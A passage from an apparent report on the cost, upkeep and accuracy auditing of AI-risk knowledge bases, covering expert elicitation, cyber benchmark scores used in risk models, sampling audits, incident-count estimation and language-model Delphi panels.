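The project used almost three times the planned labour and produced 84 times the planned number of entries. Assuming 1,800 working hours in a year, the plan allowed about two and a half hours for each rule, while the actual average was about five minutes per entry. Most of the 21 million entries must therefore have been much simpler than the rules Lenat had in mind, or programs must have helped to produce them. The plan's biggest error was underestimating how much a computer would need to know. Someone planning a knowledge base of AI risks could also underestimate how much it needs to contain, even after timing a few entries carefully.

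Dividing $120 million by 21 million gives $5.71 per statement. *How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimates that entering a statement by hand costs between $2 and $6, and that automatic extraction is 15 to 250 times cheaper. A triple is a three-part statement, such as "Paris, capital of, France". These are rough figures, calculated by dividing a whole project's cost by its output.

Some entries also cost far more than the average. If 95% of Cyc's statements had cost $1 each, the other 5% would have had to cost about $95 each to produce the same average. Entries about AI risk are likely to be among the expensive ones, because the curator often has to read a long report and decide whether the event or risk fits the definition.

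### Why probabilities cost more than facts

One person with a reliable source can enter the fact that Hospital H restored its records from backups, but estimating a probability for conditions that have never occurred takes a panel of experts. The number of probabilities to estimate can also grow very quickly.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause needs two probabilities, one for when the cause is present and one for when it is absent. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities needed.

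| Yes-or-no causes | Full table | Noisy-OR with a leak term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

In SaferAI's pilot, experts had ten minutes per question to make a private estimate and revise it. At that pace, a full probability table for ten causes would take each expert 171 hours. If the probabilities also depended on five levels of AI capability, the table would have 5,120 entries.

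The noisy-OR shortcut needs only one number per cause, the chance p that the cause produces the effect by itself. A leak term, L, covers everything not on the list. The chance of the effect is then

1 − (1 − L) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where the product includes only the causes that are present. Without a leak term, ten causes need ten numbers.

Suppose three things can force a hospital to close its emergency department. Locked records do so 50% of the time, a telephone failure 20% and a power cut 40%. The leak, which is the chance of closure when none of the three happens, is 1%. If the records are locked and the telephones fail, the chance of closure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If all three happen, it is 76%. Experts supply four numbers, and the formula calculates all eight entries in the table, one for each combination of causes.

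The formula assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone, that each does so independently, and that no cause makes another weaker or stronger. The last assumption could easily fail for hospitals. When records are locked, staff may telephone other hospitals for patients' histories, so losing the telephones as well might raise the chance of closure to 90% instead of 60%. Missing backups don't fit the formula either, because they contribute to closure only once the records are locked.

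Analysts can also count the leak term more than once. An expert who estimates how often the effect occurs when only one listed cause is present will normally include cases where something unlisted produced it. Suppose the expert gives 30% for each of two causes, and the leak is 10%. An analyst who puts 30% straight into the formula gets 56% when both causes are present. The correct answer is 46%, because the leak should count only once and the chance that each cause produces the effect by itself is only 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 22%.

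The SaferAI models avoid large tables differently. An attack in them fails as soon as any required step fails, so each step needs a probability only for the case in which all the earlier steps succeeded. A ten-step attack therefore needs ten probabilities for each level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues considered building a detailed tree of possible attacks on a typical network, but concluded that the number of expert judgements might make this impossible. Their simpler structure gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but it can be used to answer few other questions. For instance, it doesn't give the chance that one step succeeds given success at some other step.

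### Expert hours for one risk model

Murray and colleagues say that their human panel required weeks or months of part-time work, but they don't give the hours. These can be roughly calculated from the published counts, since nine experts each gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The table assumes that they worked at the pilot's pace and discussed every estimate, plus two hours of reading, which is a guess.

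| Task | Calculation | Hours per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the background material | | 2.0 |
| First estimates | 50 × 7.5 minutes | 6.3 |
| Discussion | 50 × 5 minutes | 4.2 |
| Second estimates | 50 × 2.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| Total | | 14.5 |

Nine experts would need about 130 hours. If the private estimates took twice as long, because each needs a range and a written reason, the total would be about 205 hours. The actual discussion was probably shorter, since a panel would normally concentrate on the estimates that differed most.

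At an assumed fee of $150 an hour, the panel would cost $20,000 to $31,000, or roughly $390 to $620 for each of the 50 values it produces. The cost per value is at least 65 times Paulheim's highest figure for a hand-entered fact. The estimate leaves out the cost of the organisers, the facilitators, the expert who reviewed the baseline and the research behind it. Human panels for all nine models would take 1,200 to 1,800 expert hours, which helps explain why the team used language models for the other eight.

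### Why entries go out of date

Facts in a knowledge base can go out of date within months. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two later systems then "substantially exceeded" the new trend. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9, so a risk model that still used the November figure would badly underestimate the length of tasks AI systems could complete.

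Categories can change meaning while their names stay the same. Murray and colleagues give the example of Clop, a criminal group known for both locking victims' files and threatening to publish stolen copies. It increasingly relies on the threat alone. Both methods count as extortion, but backups help only against locked files. If other groups make the same change, the link between working backups and a lower chance of payment will weaken. A curator who checks only whether attacks still count as extortion would miss this.

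The MIT repository's taxonomy began with 23 subcategories and later gained one for risks from interactions between AI systems. Older entries about such interactions stay in the wrong subcategory until somebody moves them, and counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

One edit can also disable other entries. Milton gives the example of an industrial control system with three rules. High pressure and rippling flow imply a vortex, a vortex implies unstable flow, and unstable flow at a low temperature means that the system should open a valve. If a curator changes "vortex" to "swirl" in the first rule but not the second, the system will no longer open the valve in response to a vortex, even though each rule still looks reasonable on its own.

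Such faults can accumulate unnoticed in a rule base, which is one reason Michalewicz and colleagues replaced SEAD's rules with a network. Nobody can add or remove part of a network without affecting the rest, and they consider this an advantage because it forces the curator to deal with the consequences. It also makes edits more work. Adding an eleventh cause to the ten-cause table raises the number of entries from 1,024 to 2,048, and the old entries also need revision because each was an average over cases with and without the new cause. With noisy-OR, the curator adds one number and reduces the leak, which used to include the new cause.

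Late reports make recent counts in incident records too low. Suppose 100 incidents happen every quarter, and people report 40 of them in the same quarter, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after and the last 10 a quarter later. A chart drawn at the end of the year will show 100 incidents for the first quarter, then 90, 70 and 40. The apparent fall of 60% comes entirely from the delay. Curators can correct for this by dividing each quarter's count by the share of reports that normally arrives in the time elapsed, but only if the delay stays about the same.

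Finally, a knowledge base may lose its maintainers or its funding. Cyc's owner withdrew the free version in 2017. Google bought Freebase, a large collection of general facts that volunteers had helped build, in 2010 and announced in 2014 that it would close. Users could keep copies of both, but they had to update those copies themselves. A project that depends on short research grants is at least as likely to lose support, because funders tend to prefer paying for a new database to maintaining an old one.

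### Half the rules in a year

XCON shows that even a successful system can need a lot of upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, began using it in 1980 to check that each customer's order included all the necessary parts and that they would fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had written the first version, which had fewer than 1,000 rules. By 1987, according to a paper by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year.

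That is 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. If each change took two hours to write and test, the work would have taken three to four people full time. The rules changed mainly because the products did. A new disk drive might need its own cable and power supply, and each could conflict with rules for older machines. As the rule base grew, changes became harder to make safely, and the company rebuilt XCON in a language designed to make its rules easier to maintain.

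Digital evidently thought XCON was worth maintaining. In 1989, two of its managers estimated that XCON and related systems were saving the company more than $40 million a year. But Digital designed the products XCON described, so the maintainers could learn of changes in advance, and they could test new rules against real orders. Curators of AI risk knowledge bases often learn about a new system when everyone else does, and few of their entries can be checked quickly against outcomes.

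### Benchmark scores in the cyber risk models

Updating the SaferAI models with new scores on Cybench and BountyBench takes little work until AI systems can solve every task. The table compares the scores the team assumed for the best systems of October 2025 with other published results.

| Benchmark | Assumed in the risk models | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, 100% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
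| BountyBench | 12.5% | 40% to 67.5% for exploiting known flaws and 45% to 60% for repairing them, in 2025 |

The newer Cybench results come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary, Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable systems. The company ran only 35 of the 40 exercises, but even if Mythos Preview had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%, far above the assumed 55%. The report appeared in April 2026, four months after the risk models, and a new panel might have taken that long to organise.

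The BountyBench scores differ mainly because they are for different tasks. The 12.5% score is for finding a flaw without being told about it, while the Stanford AI Lab's higher scores are for exploiting or repairing a flaw that somebody has already found. The published scores seem to stop in 2025, so they can't show how much the risk has changed since then.

Not every estimate in the models needs a new panel:

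- The values linked to Cybench need one most urgently. In the hospital example, the panel gave a 75% chance of entry for a system that solves the hardest of five exercises. Every later system will get the same 75%, however much better it is. The figure may also be too low for current systems, because the experts had to imagine one that mostly fails at anything harder.
- The values linked to BountyBench can stay for now. Assessors first need to test current systems on it and look up the matching values. If those systems solve nearly everything, these values will need a new panel too.
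- The baselines without AI help can stay as a historical reference, but curators should update anything that has changed for other reasons, such as the size of ransoms. This is getting harder as criminals adopt AI, because new crime statistics increasingly include its effects.
- The parameters with a baseline of at least 85%, which the team never put to the panel, matter less. AI help can multiply each of them by at most 1.18, although three at that limit would together raise the risk by 63%.

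A new panel needs a benchmark with harder tasks. One candidate is *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on 41 known software flaws and scores them on a ladder of increasingly serious results. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41, which left room for improvement. The ladder would also give experts clearly defined levels to consider. But scores depend partly on the software that connects the AI system to the test, and the size of this effect varies between systems, so curators would have to record that software along with each score.

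Tests on simulated company networks are another possibility, and they resemble real attacks more closely than isolated exercises do. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview completed one simulation that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on another that imitated industrial control equipment. The simulated networks lacked many of the defences a real company would have, so experts would still have to judge how the results apply to real companies.

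How long a new benchmark lasts depends on how much harder its tasks are than those current systems can do. If its hardest task is 16 times as long as the longest that AI systems can complete, the benchmark will last until the length they can complete has doubled four times. That would take 32 months at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, but 19 months at the rate it estimated three months later. Organisers could make switching benchmarks less disruptive by including the old benchmark's hardest task in the new questionnaire. If the new panel gave 60% for that task and the old panel had given 75%, part of any later change in the estimates would be due to the change of experts.

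### The case for building by hand

A program could extract entries for a fraction of the price, so curators need a good reason to write them by hand. One reason is provenance, the record of where an entry came from. A curator can note that a 25% baseline came from eight experts in March and that the range excludes the answers of two who misread the question. An insurer who disputes the figure then knows whom to ask and what to check. Programs can store sources too, but somebody has to decide whether a source supports the exact claim.

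Hand-written entries also make the reasons for a conclusion easier to inspect. With another program, TEIRESIAS, doctors could ask why MYCIN had identified a microbe as staphylococcus and see the rule and the facts that had triggered it. A doctor who thought the stain was unreliable could reject the conclusion for that reason. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for publishing detailed risk models, since experts can then pinpoint where they disagree. This benefit shrinks as the knowledge base grows, and few people could have followed all 6,200 rules in XCON.

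Control over definitions may be the strongest reason to build a knowledge base by hand. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, so its editors can record an event before a court or regulator has ruled on it. An insurer setting a premium might want only confirmed losses. Both rules are reasonable, but they produce different counts, and a program that collects reports without a fixed rule may mix alleged and confirmed harms.

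People don't have to write the whole knowledge base by hand. A regulator could have a program gather news reports about attacks on hospitals, while staff define what counts as an attack, work out the causal links, and estimate the few probabilities that could change the decision.

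## How the accuracy of a knowledge base is checked

The regulator's knowledge base contains news reports gathered by a program, along with definitions, links and probabilities added by staff. An insurer who wants to use it will ask how accurate it is. A knowledge base can be good in one respect and poor in another, so a single percentage can't answer that question. The table separates four properties and gives an invented case that fails on only one of them.

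| Property | Case that fails only here | What can reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | One entry records a 25% chance as 25 and another records a 40% chance as 0.40, so multiplying them gives 10 instead of 0.10 | A program |
| Truth | "Hospital H paid nothing", when it secretly paid | A person with an outside source |
| Completeness | A correct list of 200 attacks that omits the hospitals that paid quietly | A second list from a different source |
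| Usefulness | A correct chance of payment for all hospitals together, when the insurer must set separate premiums for those with and without backups | Someone who knows what the decision is |

### What a program can check

A program can test every entry against rules that the curators have written. It can flag a category that no longer exists, an incident dated before the release of the AI system involved, or a set of mutually exclusive outcomes whose chances add up to 105%. If criminals can't collect a ransom without first getting into the network, it can also flag a chance of payment that exceeds the chance of entry. These checks take almost no effort to repeat, so curators can run them after every edit. One of them would have caught the industrial control rule that stopped working when a curator changed "vortex" to "swirl".

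Entries that are consistent with each other can still be false. Ojha and Talukdar (2016), in *KGEval*, give an example of eight entries about an ice hockey team in Detroit. Two of them, that the Taj Mahal is a state and that Detroit is a city in that state, are consistent but false. They add that nobody can fully automate the work of checking whether entries are true, because a program that could recognise false entries could also keep them out in the first place.

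Rules can still reduce the number of facts a person has to judge. If someone confirms that an arena is the home stadium of a team, a program can conclude that the arena is a stadium and the team is a sports team. In the Detroit example, a person judges three facts and the program works out the other five, which gives the correct accuracy of 75%. The method assumes its rules are true, which is safer for stadiums than for crime. For example, a rule that attackers who lock a hospital's records want money would be wrong whenever the attackers only wanted to cause damage.

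### A random sample of entries

The usual way to estimate how many entries are true is to draw some at random, have someone judge each one against an outside source, and report the share that are correct with an interval around it. If 45 of 50 are correct, the best single estimate is 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

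where p is 0.9, n is 50 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 79% to 96%, so the audit can't tell a very good knowledge base from one with an error in every five entries.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 82% to 98% here. It works badly when nearly all the entries are correct. If all 50 had been correct, it would have given 100% to 100%, wrongly implying certainty that the whole knowledge base is correct, while the Wilson interval would have been 93% to 100%. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) advise against the simple formula for this reason and prefer an exact interval that also accounts for the size of the collection.

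The simple formula is good enough for planning. For a margin of 3 percentage points near 90% accuracy, an audit needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 384.2, or 385 entries, and the Wilson interval is almost the same at that sample size. The audit would take 64 hours at ten minutes an entry. Halving the margin would require four times as many entries. Smaller knowledge bases need fewer because the sample covers a larger share of them, so about 278 would be enough for a knowledge base of 1,000 entries.

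Klie and colleagues found that projects seldom justify the size of the samples they inspect, which are often too small. They calculate that if 10% of 1,000 entries are wrong, inspecting 100 entries gives an estimate of the error rate with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, and inspecting 200 reduces that margin to 3.75.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the auditor's mistakes. Suppose 95% of the entries are true, and the auditor wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones. On average, she will judge about 91% of the entries to be true (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20). A larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting this error.

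A plain random sample also gives every entry the same chance of being checked, however important it is. If a knowledge base holds 900 facts about incidents and 100 probabilities, a sample of 50 will include only about five probabilities, although the risk estimate may depend mostly on the probabilities. The auditor can sample the two groups separately and weight the results by the size of each group. If a dozen entries account for most of the estimated risk, she should check them all.

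### Entries that share a document

Drawing entries one at a time wastes reading time when each document is the source of several entries. Suppose it takes ten minutes to read an incident report and one minute to judge an entry against it. In a large knowledge base, nearly every entry drawn at random will come from a different report, so checking 227 entries takes about 42 hours. With cluster sampling, the auditor draws 100 reports and judges five entries from each, so she can check 500 entries in 25 hours.

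Those 500 entries carry less information than 500 independent ones, because a curator who misunderstood a report probably got several entries wrong. If the errors within a report have a correlation of ρ, and the auditor judges m entries from each, her n entries are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 500 are worth 227, so clustering achieves the same precision in 25 hours instead of 42. Above a correlation of about two thirds, it saves nothing. An auditor who forgets the correction and treats the 500 as independent will report an interval that is about a third too narrow.

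If a reviewer gives every report the same chance of selection and averages the results, entries from short reports count for too much. A common remedy is to make each report's chance of selection proportional to its number of entries. The reviewer must also define the groups without using information about which entries are correct.

Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, used such a design to estimate the accuracy of 11,184 links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. They grouped identical terms so that a reviewer could judge several uses of a term in a row. After 2,749 judgements, they estimated the accuracy at 91.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. They calculated that judging the clustered links took about 29% less time than judging a simple random sample of the same size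 would have. But by the ordinary formula, about 134 independently drawn links would have given the same margin. The 29% is therefore the time saved per link judged, and it doesn't show that their design was the fastest way to reach that margin.

### A verdict instead of an estimate

An insurer may only need to know whether a knowledge base is good enough to use. She can decide this without estimating its error rate by using acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery. She chooses in advance an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, how often she is willing to reject a good knowledge base, and how often she is willing to accept a bad one.

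For example, a reviewer might judge 80 randomly chosen entries from a large knowledge base and accept it if no more than seven are wrong. A knowledge base with 5% of its entries wrong will pass about 95% of the time, and one with 15% wrong will pass about 7% of the time. If 10% are wrong, it will pass about 45% of the time, so the test doesn't reliably accept or reject knowledge bases with error rates between 5% and 15%.

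She can save more work by judging the entries one by one and stopping as soon as the verdict is clear. Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can cut the sample by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. They tried it on a language dataset in which 6.4% of the sentences had errors, setting 2% as the acceptable rate and 5% as unacceptable. Estimating the rate to within 2 points would have taken 288 or 443 judgements, depending on the rate they assumed beforehand. An acceptance plan with a fixed sample size took 278, and judging one by one took about 98 on average. The saving was unusually large because 6.4% is clearly over the limit.

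Part of the saving comes from weaker requirements, since that plan tolerated a 20% chance of passing a dataset at the unacceptable rate and gives the insurer a verdict but only a rough idea of the error rate. The stated guarantees also depend on random draws and independent errors, so they no longer hold if one misread report produced six of the eight errors that led to a rejection.

### When better confidence scores help an audit

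An auditor who wants to repair errors as well as count them should start with the entries most likely to be wrong. Programs that extract facts from text can give each fact a confidence score. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much it helps to improve those scores. They had language models extract facts from 500 documents with an answer key, then simulated a reviewer who fixes every error she looks at. The table covers the 8,440 facts extracted by one of the models, GPT-4.1, of which 5,850 (69%) were wrong according to the answer key. The improved ranking added a second model's opinion on whether the document supported each fact.

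| Share reviewed | Facts reviewed | Errors found, original ranking | Errors found, improved ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 844 | 831 | 840 |
| 20% | 1,688 | 1,655 | 1,681 |
| 30% | 2,532 | 2,437 | 2,518 |

The second opinion made the ranking clearly better at separating errors from correct items, but at a 10% budget it found only nine more errors, because almost everything the reviewer checked under the original ranking was already an error. At a 30% budget, it found 81 more. On two further sets of documents, the second opinion clearly improved results in three of the four combinations of model and budget that Lin and colleagues tested.

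Better scores should help more when a knowledge base has fewer errors, and most hand-built ones presumably have far fewer than this one. When the researchers removed wrong facts until 80% of the remaining facts were right, the gain from better scores at a 10% review budget rose from 9 extra errors found to 56, out of roughly 320 reviews.

They also tested a shortcut for reviewing entries that many others depend on. The reviewer multiplies the chance that a shared entry is wrong by the number of facts that use it, and starts with the highest product. This left between 4.0 and 4.7 percentage points more of the errors uncorrected than a plan that counted only the facts a correction would make fully right. For example, suppose 40 incident records depend on a faulty definition of "regional hospital", and 30 of them also have a wrong date. Correcting the definition makes only ten records fully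 right, but the shortcut counts all 40.

A reviewer can remove an error by replacing it with a correct fact or by deleting it. With a 20% budget on the GPT-4.1 facts, and with repairs to shared entries allowed, the second opinion raised the number of errors removed from 1,658 to 1,685. But the number that the reviewer replaced with a correct fact fell from 345 to 288, because the new queue contained more errors that she could only delete.

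The error rate in a ranked queue also can't be used to estimate the accuracy of the whole collection. In the original queue, 98.5% of the first 844 facts were wrong, compared with 69% of the whole collection. An auditor who wants both to repair errors and to estimate accuracy has to set aside part of her time to check a random sample.

The answer key may have been incomplete. Two other language models judged that the document supported about 16% of the GPT-4.1 facts marked wrong, and that the key had simply omitted them. If those judgments were right, 42% of the extracted facts were correct, not 31%.

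### Agreement between coders

When there is no answer key, curators often have two people code the same entries independently and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of entries on which they agree, but two coders can agree often by chance if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

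Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether an AI system contributed to the harm.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 80 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 5 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 reports. The first answers "yes" 90% of the time and the second 85%, so if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of reports. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.32, which is low. If the four cells had been 45, 10, 5 and 40, the coders would also have agreed on 85 reports, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70.

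Kappa can vary greatly between questions about the same entries. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the two judging models had a kappa of 0.87 to 0.91 on whether a name pointed to the right person or place, but only 0.39 to 0.45 on whether the stated relation between two things was right. In an incident database, kappa would probably be much higher for the country where an incident happened than for the part AI played in it. Curators should therefore publish a kappa for each field, since a very unreliable field could go unnoticed in an average.

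High agreement between coders doesn't show that their answers are true. If two coders each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, independently, they agree on 82% of entries and are both wrong on only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every entry and are both wrong on 10%. Shared mistakes are likely when both coders read the same press release or follow the same badly written instructions. For example, if the instructions said to count an incident as caused by AI whenever its report mentions AI, the coders would agree on nearly every entry but make many false ones. Klie and colleagues point to widely used datasets that contain many errors despite high agreement.

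Low agreement is easier to interpret, because at least one coder must be wrong or the question must be unclear. Curators can use it to find definitions that need rewriting before anyone codes the remaining entries.

### Planted errors

Outside sources can seldom confirm a probability such as a 25% chance of payment, so an auditor may have to test the review process instead. SaferAI ran one such test, in which a specialist objected to all three false figures among twelve baseline probabilities. Based on the published record, that result appears weaker than it sounds.

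| Attackers' task | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running their own software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this to stop attackers |

The specialist knew that the set might contain false values. He clearly rejected the third figure, but "a little high" is a mild response to the other two. Murray and colleagues don't report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates. If he objected to only the three false ones, the result is impressive, because someone picking three of the twelve at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of choosing those three. If he objected to eight of the twelve, he would have had a 25% chance of including all three by luck.

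A test with one reviewer and three errors can show that this reviewer, when forewarned, is able to notice errors of this size in this subject, but not how often he would notice them. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The test provides even less evidence about other reviewers, or about biology or loss of control, where Murray and colleagues also hope to use their method.

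The test also does not show that the nine genuine estimates, or the three original values, are true. The reviewer's opinion was closer to the team's original values than to the false ones, but this again shows only that the reviewer and the team agreed, and both may have relied on the same industry reports. The team itself marked each of the three original values with a warning that the source material was weak.

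Curators could also use a larger test to estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose they plant 20 errors of different sizes, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about three quarters of the genuine errors, so there were about 16 and about four remain. Genuine errors are probably harder to find, because the people who wrote the entries have already missed them.

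### Comparison with later outcomes

Back-testing compares old entries with what happened afterwards. The invented entry at the start of this report gives a 25% chance, with a plausible range of 10% to 45%, that a hospital pays after criminals break in without AI help. Suppose insurers then record 40 such break-ins and 18 payments, a rate of 45%. If the true chance were 25%, only about one in 200 sets of 40 break-ins would lead to 18 or more payments. The 25% estimate was therefore probably too low for these hospitals, although the observed rate is still within the plausible range, at its upper limit.

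The curator still has to check whether the 40 cases match the entry's conditions. Insured hospitals may pay more readily than others, and some of the criminals may have used AI, so their cases wouldn't test a baseline without AI help. Latent quantities generally have this problem, but an insurer with enough cases can at least leave out those that clearly don't fit.

Back-testing also requires dated copies of the knowledge base. If curators overwrite the 25% estimate as soon as the first payments come in, nobody can later check how accurate it was. The entries that get tested won't be typical, because outcomes arrive soonest for common events. A good record on ordinary ransoms is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of entries for a disaster that has never happened.

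Murray and colleagues give an example of a result that would count against a whole risk model. If the model predicts that AI help will multiply the damage by ten, but consistently collected yearly figures show no effect, they would review its estimates and the variables it includes. They prefer such tests to comparisons between two estimation methods because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

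### Estimating what is missing

None of these checks detects an incident that nobody entered. The overlap between two incident databases can be used to estimate how many incidents are missing. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose database A has 200 attacks on hospitals, database B has 150, and 60 appear in both. A therefore contains 40% of B's attacks. If B's attacks are typical of all attacks, A contains about 40% of all attacks, so the total is about 200/0.4 = 500. The two databases together list 290 different attacks, which leaves about 210 that neither has recorded.

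The calculation requires an attack's presence in one database to be unrelated to its presence in the other. Incident databases do not meet this condition because they rely on the same news. The next example has 1,000 attacks, and each database independently picks up 60% of the widely reported ones and 5% of the rest.

| | True number | In each database | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 300 | 180 | 108 |
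| Barely reported | 700 | 35 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 215 | 110 |

The formula gives 215 × 215/110 = 420, less than half the true number. Both editors found the same famous cases without copying from each other, and the large overlap makes the databases look more complete than they are. If one editor had copied from the other, the estimate would be even lower.

Other faults raise the estimate. If the person comparing A and B misses 15 of the 60 shared attacks because the two databases describe them differently, the estimated total rises from 500 to 667. It also rises if one database concentrates on large hospitals and the other on small ones. Because some faults raise the estimate and others lower it, a single estimate from two databases can't be taken as either a minimum or a maximum.

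A better second list comes from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as confidential insurance claims or reports that hospitals must file by law. If a regulator's files contain 50 attacks and A lists ten of them, A holds about 20% of all attacks, and the estimated total rises from 500 to 1,000.

Combining several similar sources may still miss most of the facts that a single source misses. Lin and colleagues compared five model set-ups on the same documents, for which the answer key listed 17,284 facts. The best set-up found 22% of them, and all five together found only 35%.

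### When precision stops mattering

A curator can use sensitivity analysis to find out when more precise probabilities would no longer change a conclusion. This involves varying the entries and watching the result. Ng and Abramson (1990), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, use the term "flat maximum" for the point beyond which small changes are unlikely to matter. MYCIN, the early medical program, seems to have reached one. Ng and Abramson cite an analysis in which its diagnoses were generally the same whether or not it used the certainty numbers attached to its rules.

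Pathfinder, a Bayesian network for diagnosing lymph node diseases, behaved very differently. Ng and Abramson ran it on 60 classic cases with known diagnoses, then added random noise to all its conditional probabilities at once and ran the cases again. They made five noisy versions of the network at each noise level. The noise averaged zero, and the table gives its standard deviation, or typical size.

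| Noise added to the probabilities | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% |

Noise of half a percentage point multiplied the number of wrong diagnoses by six. This may be because half a point is a large change to a small probability, since it can turn 0.1% into 0.6%. That would matter for AI risk, where many important probabilities are small. An analyst testing such a model should multiply and divide its probabilities by a factor as well as adding and subtracting points.

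The starting probabilities of the diseases mattered less than the conditional probabilities linking diseases to symptoms. Replacing the expert's starting probabilities with equal ones reduced correct diagnoses to 88.3%, but replacing all the conditional probabilities with random numbers left the system almost useless. Diagnoses that relied on a single sign were also easier to change than those that drew on many.

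Ng and Abramson conclude that the expert's numbers were already good and that refining them further would probably not have helped. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second isn't. Pathfinder got all but one case right, so this test could hardly have shown an improvement. Random changes to good numbers will usually make them worse, even if a well-informed correction to one of them would make them better.

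In a risk model that multiplies its quantities, raising any one of them by 10% raises the expected loss by 10%, but such a change can still leave the decision the same. In the earlier hospital example, AI help raised the expected annual loss from $40 million to $119 million, partly because the chance of success rose to 15%. A safeguard that removed the whole increase for $20 million a year would be worth buying as long as the chance of success with AI help was above 7.6%, so there would be no need to find out whether the true figure is 14% or 16%. If the safeguard cost $75 million a year, the threshold would be 14.5%, and another round with the panel might well be worth the money.

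## Language models in place of experts and curators

Each time a benchmark no longer distinguishes between AI systems, a risk model built on it needs new estimates. SaferAI reports in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that its human panel on extortion cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. (An estimate that assumed a fee of $150 an hour put the cost at $20,000 to $31,000, so the experts probably charged less or worked faster.) Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to panels simulated by a language model. A run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

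At those prices, a regulator could rerun the whole questionnaire whenever a developer releases a new system. The saving is worthwhile only if the estimates are about as good as a human panel's, and nobody can check that directly because most of the quantities are latent.

### The steps of Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz call their method Scalable Delphi. It follows the human procedure, with a language model in every role:

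1. The organiser writes an evidence pack containing the exact question, the assumptions, the baseline and any data, such as the text of a security exercise.
2. A program sends the pack to five simulated panelists, which all run on the same language model but have different personas.
3. Each panelist returns a best guess, a plausible range and written reasons, without access to the others' answers.
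4. The model also acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values and the points of agreement, without naming panelists or recommending a number.
5. Each panelist receives the summary and revises or confirms its estimate. The program then takes the mean, or the median if the answers are skewed.

For questions about cyber attacks, the personas are a defender with ten years' experience detecting intrusions, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona is only a description in the instructions, so it adds no knowledge the model lacks. A person still has to write the question and choose the evidence.

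### Predicting scores that are already known

Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on published scores from three cybersecurity benchmarks: BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which covers 1,507 software flaws. They hid each AI system's score in turn, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the systems, and asked for the missing number. The revised version of their paper, whose figures differ from those in the February 2026 abstract, gives these results for the two leading models.

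| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

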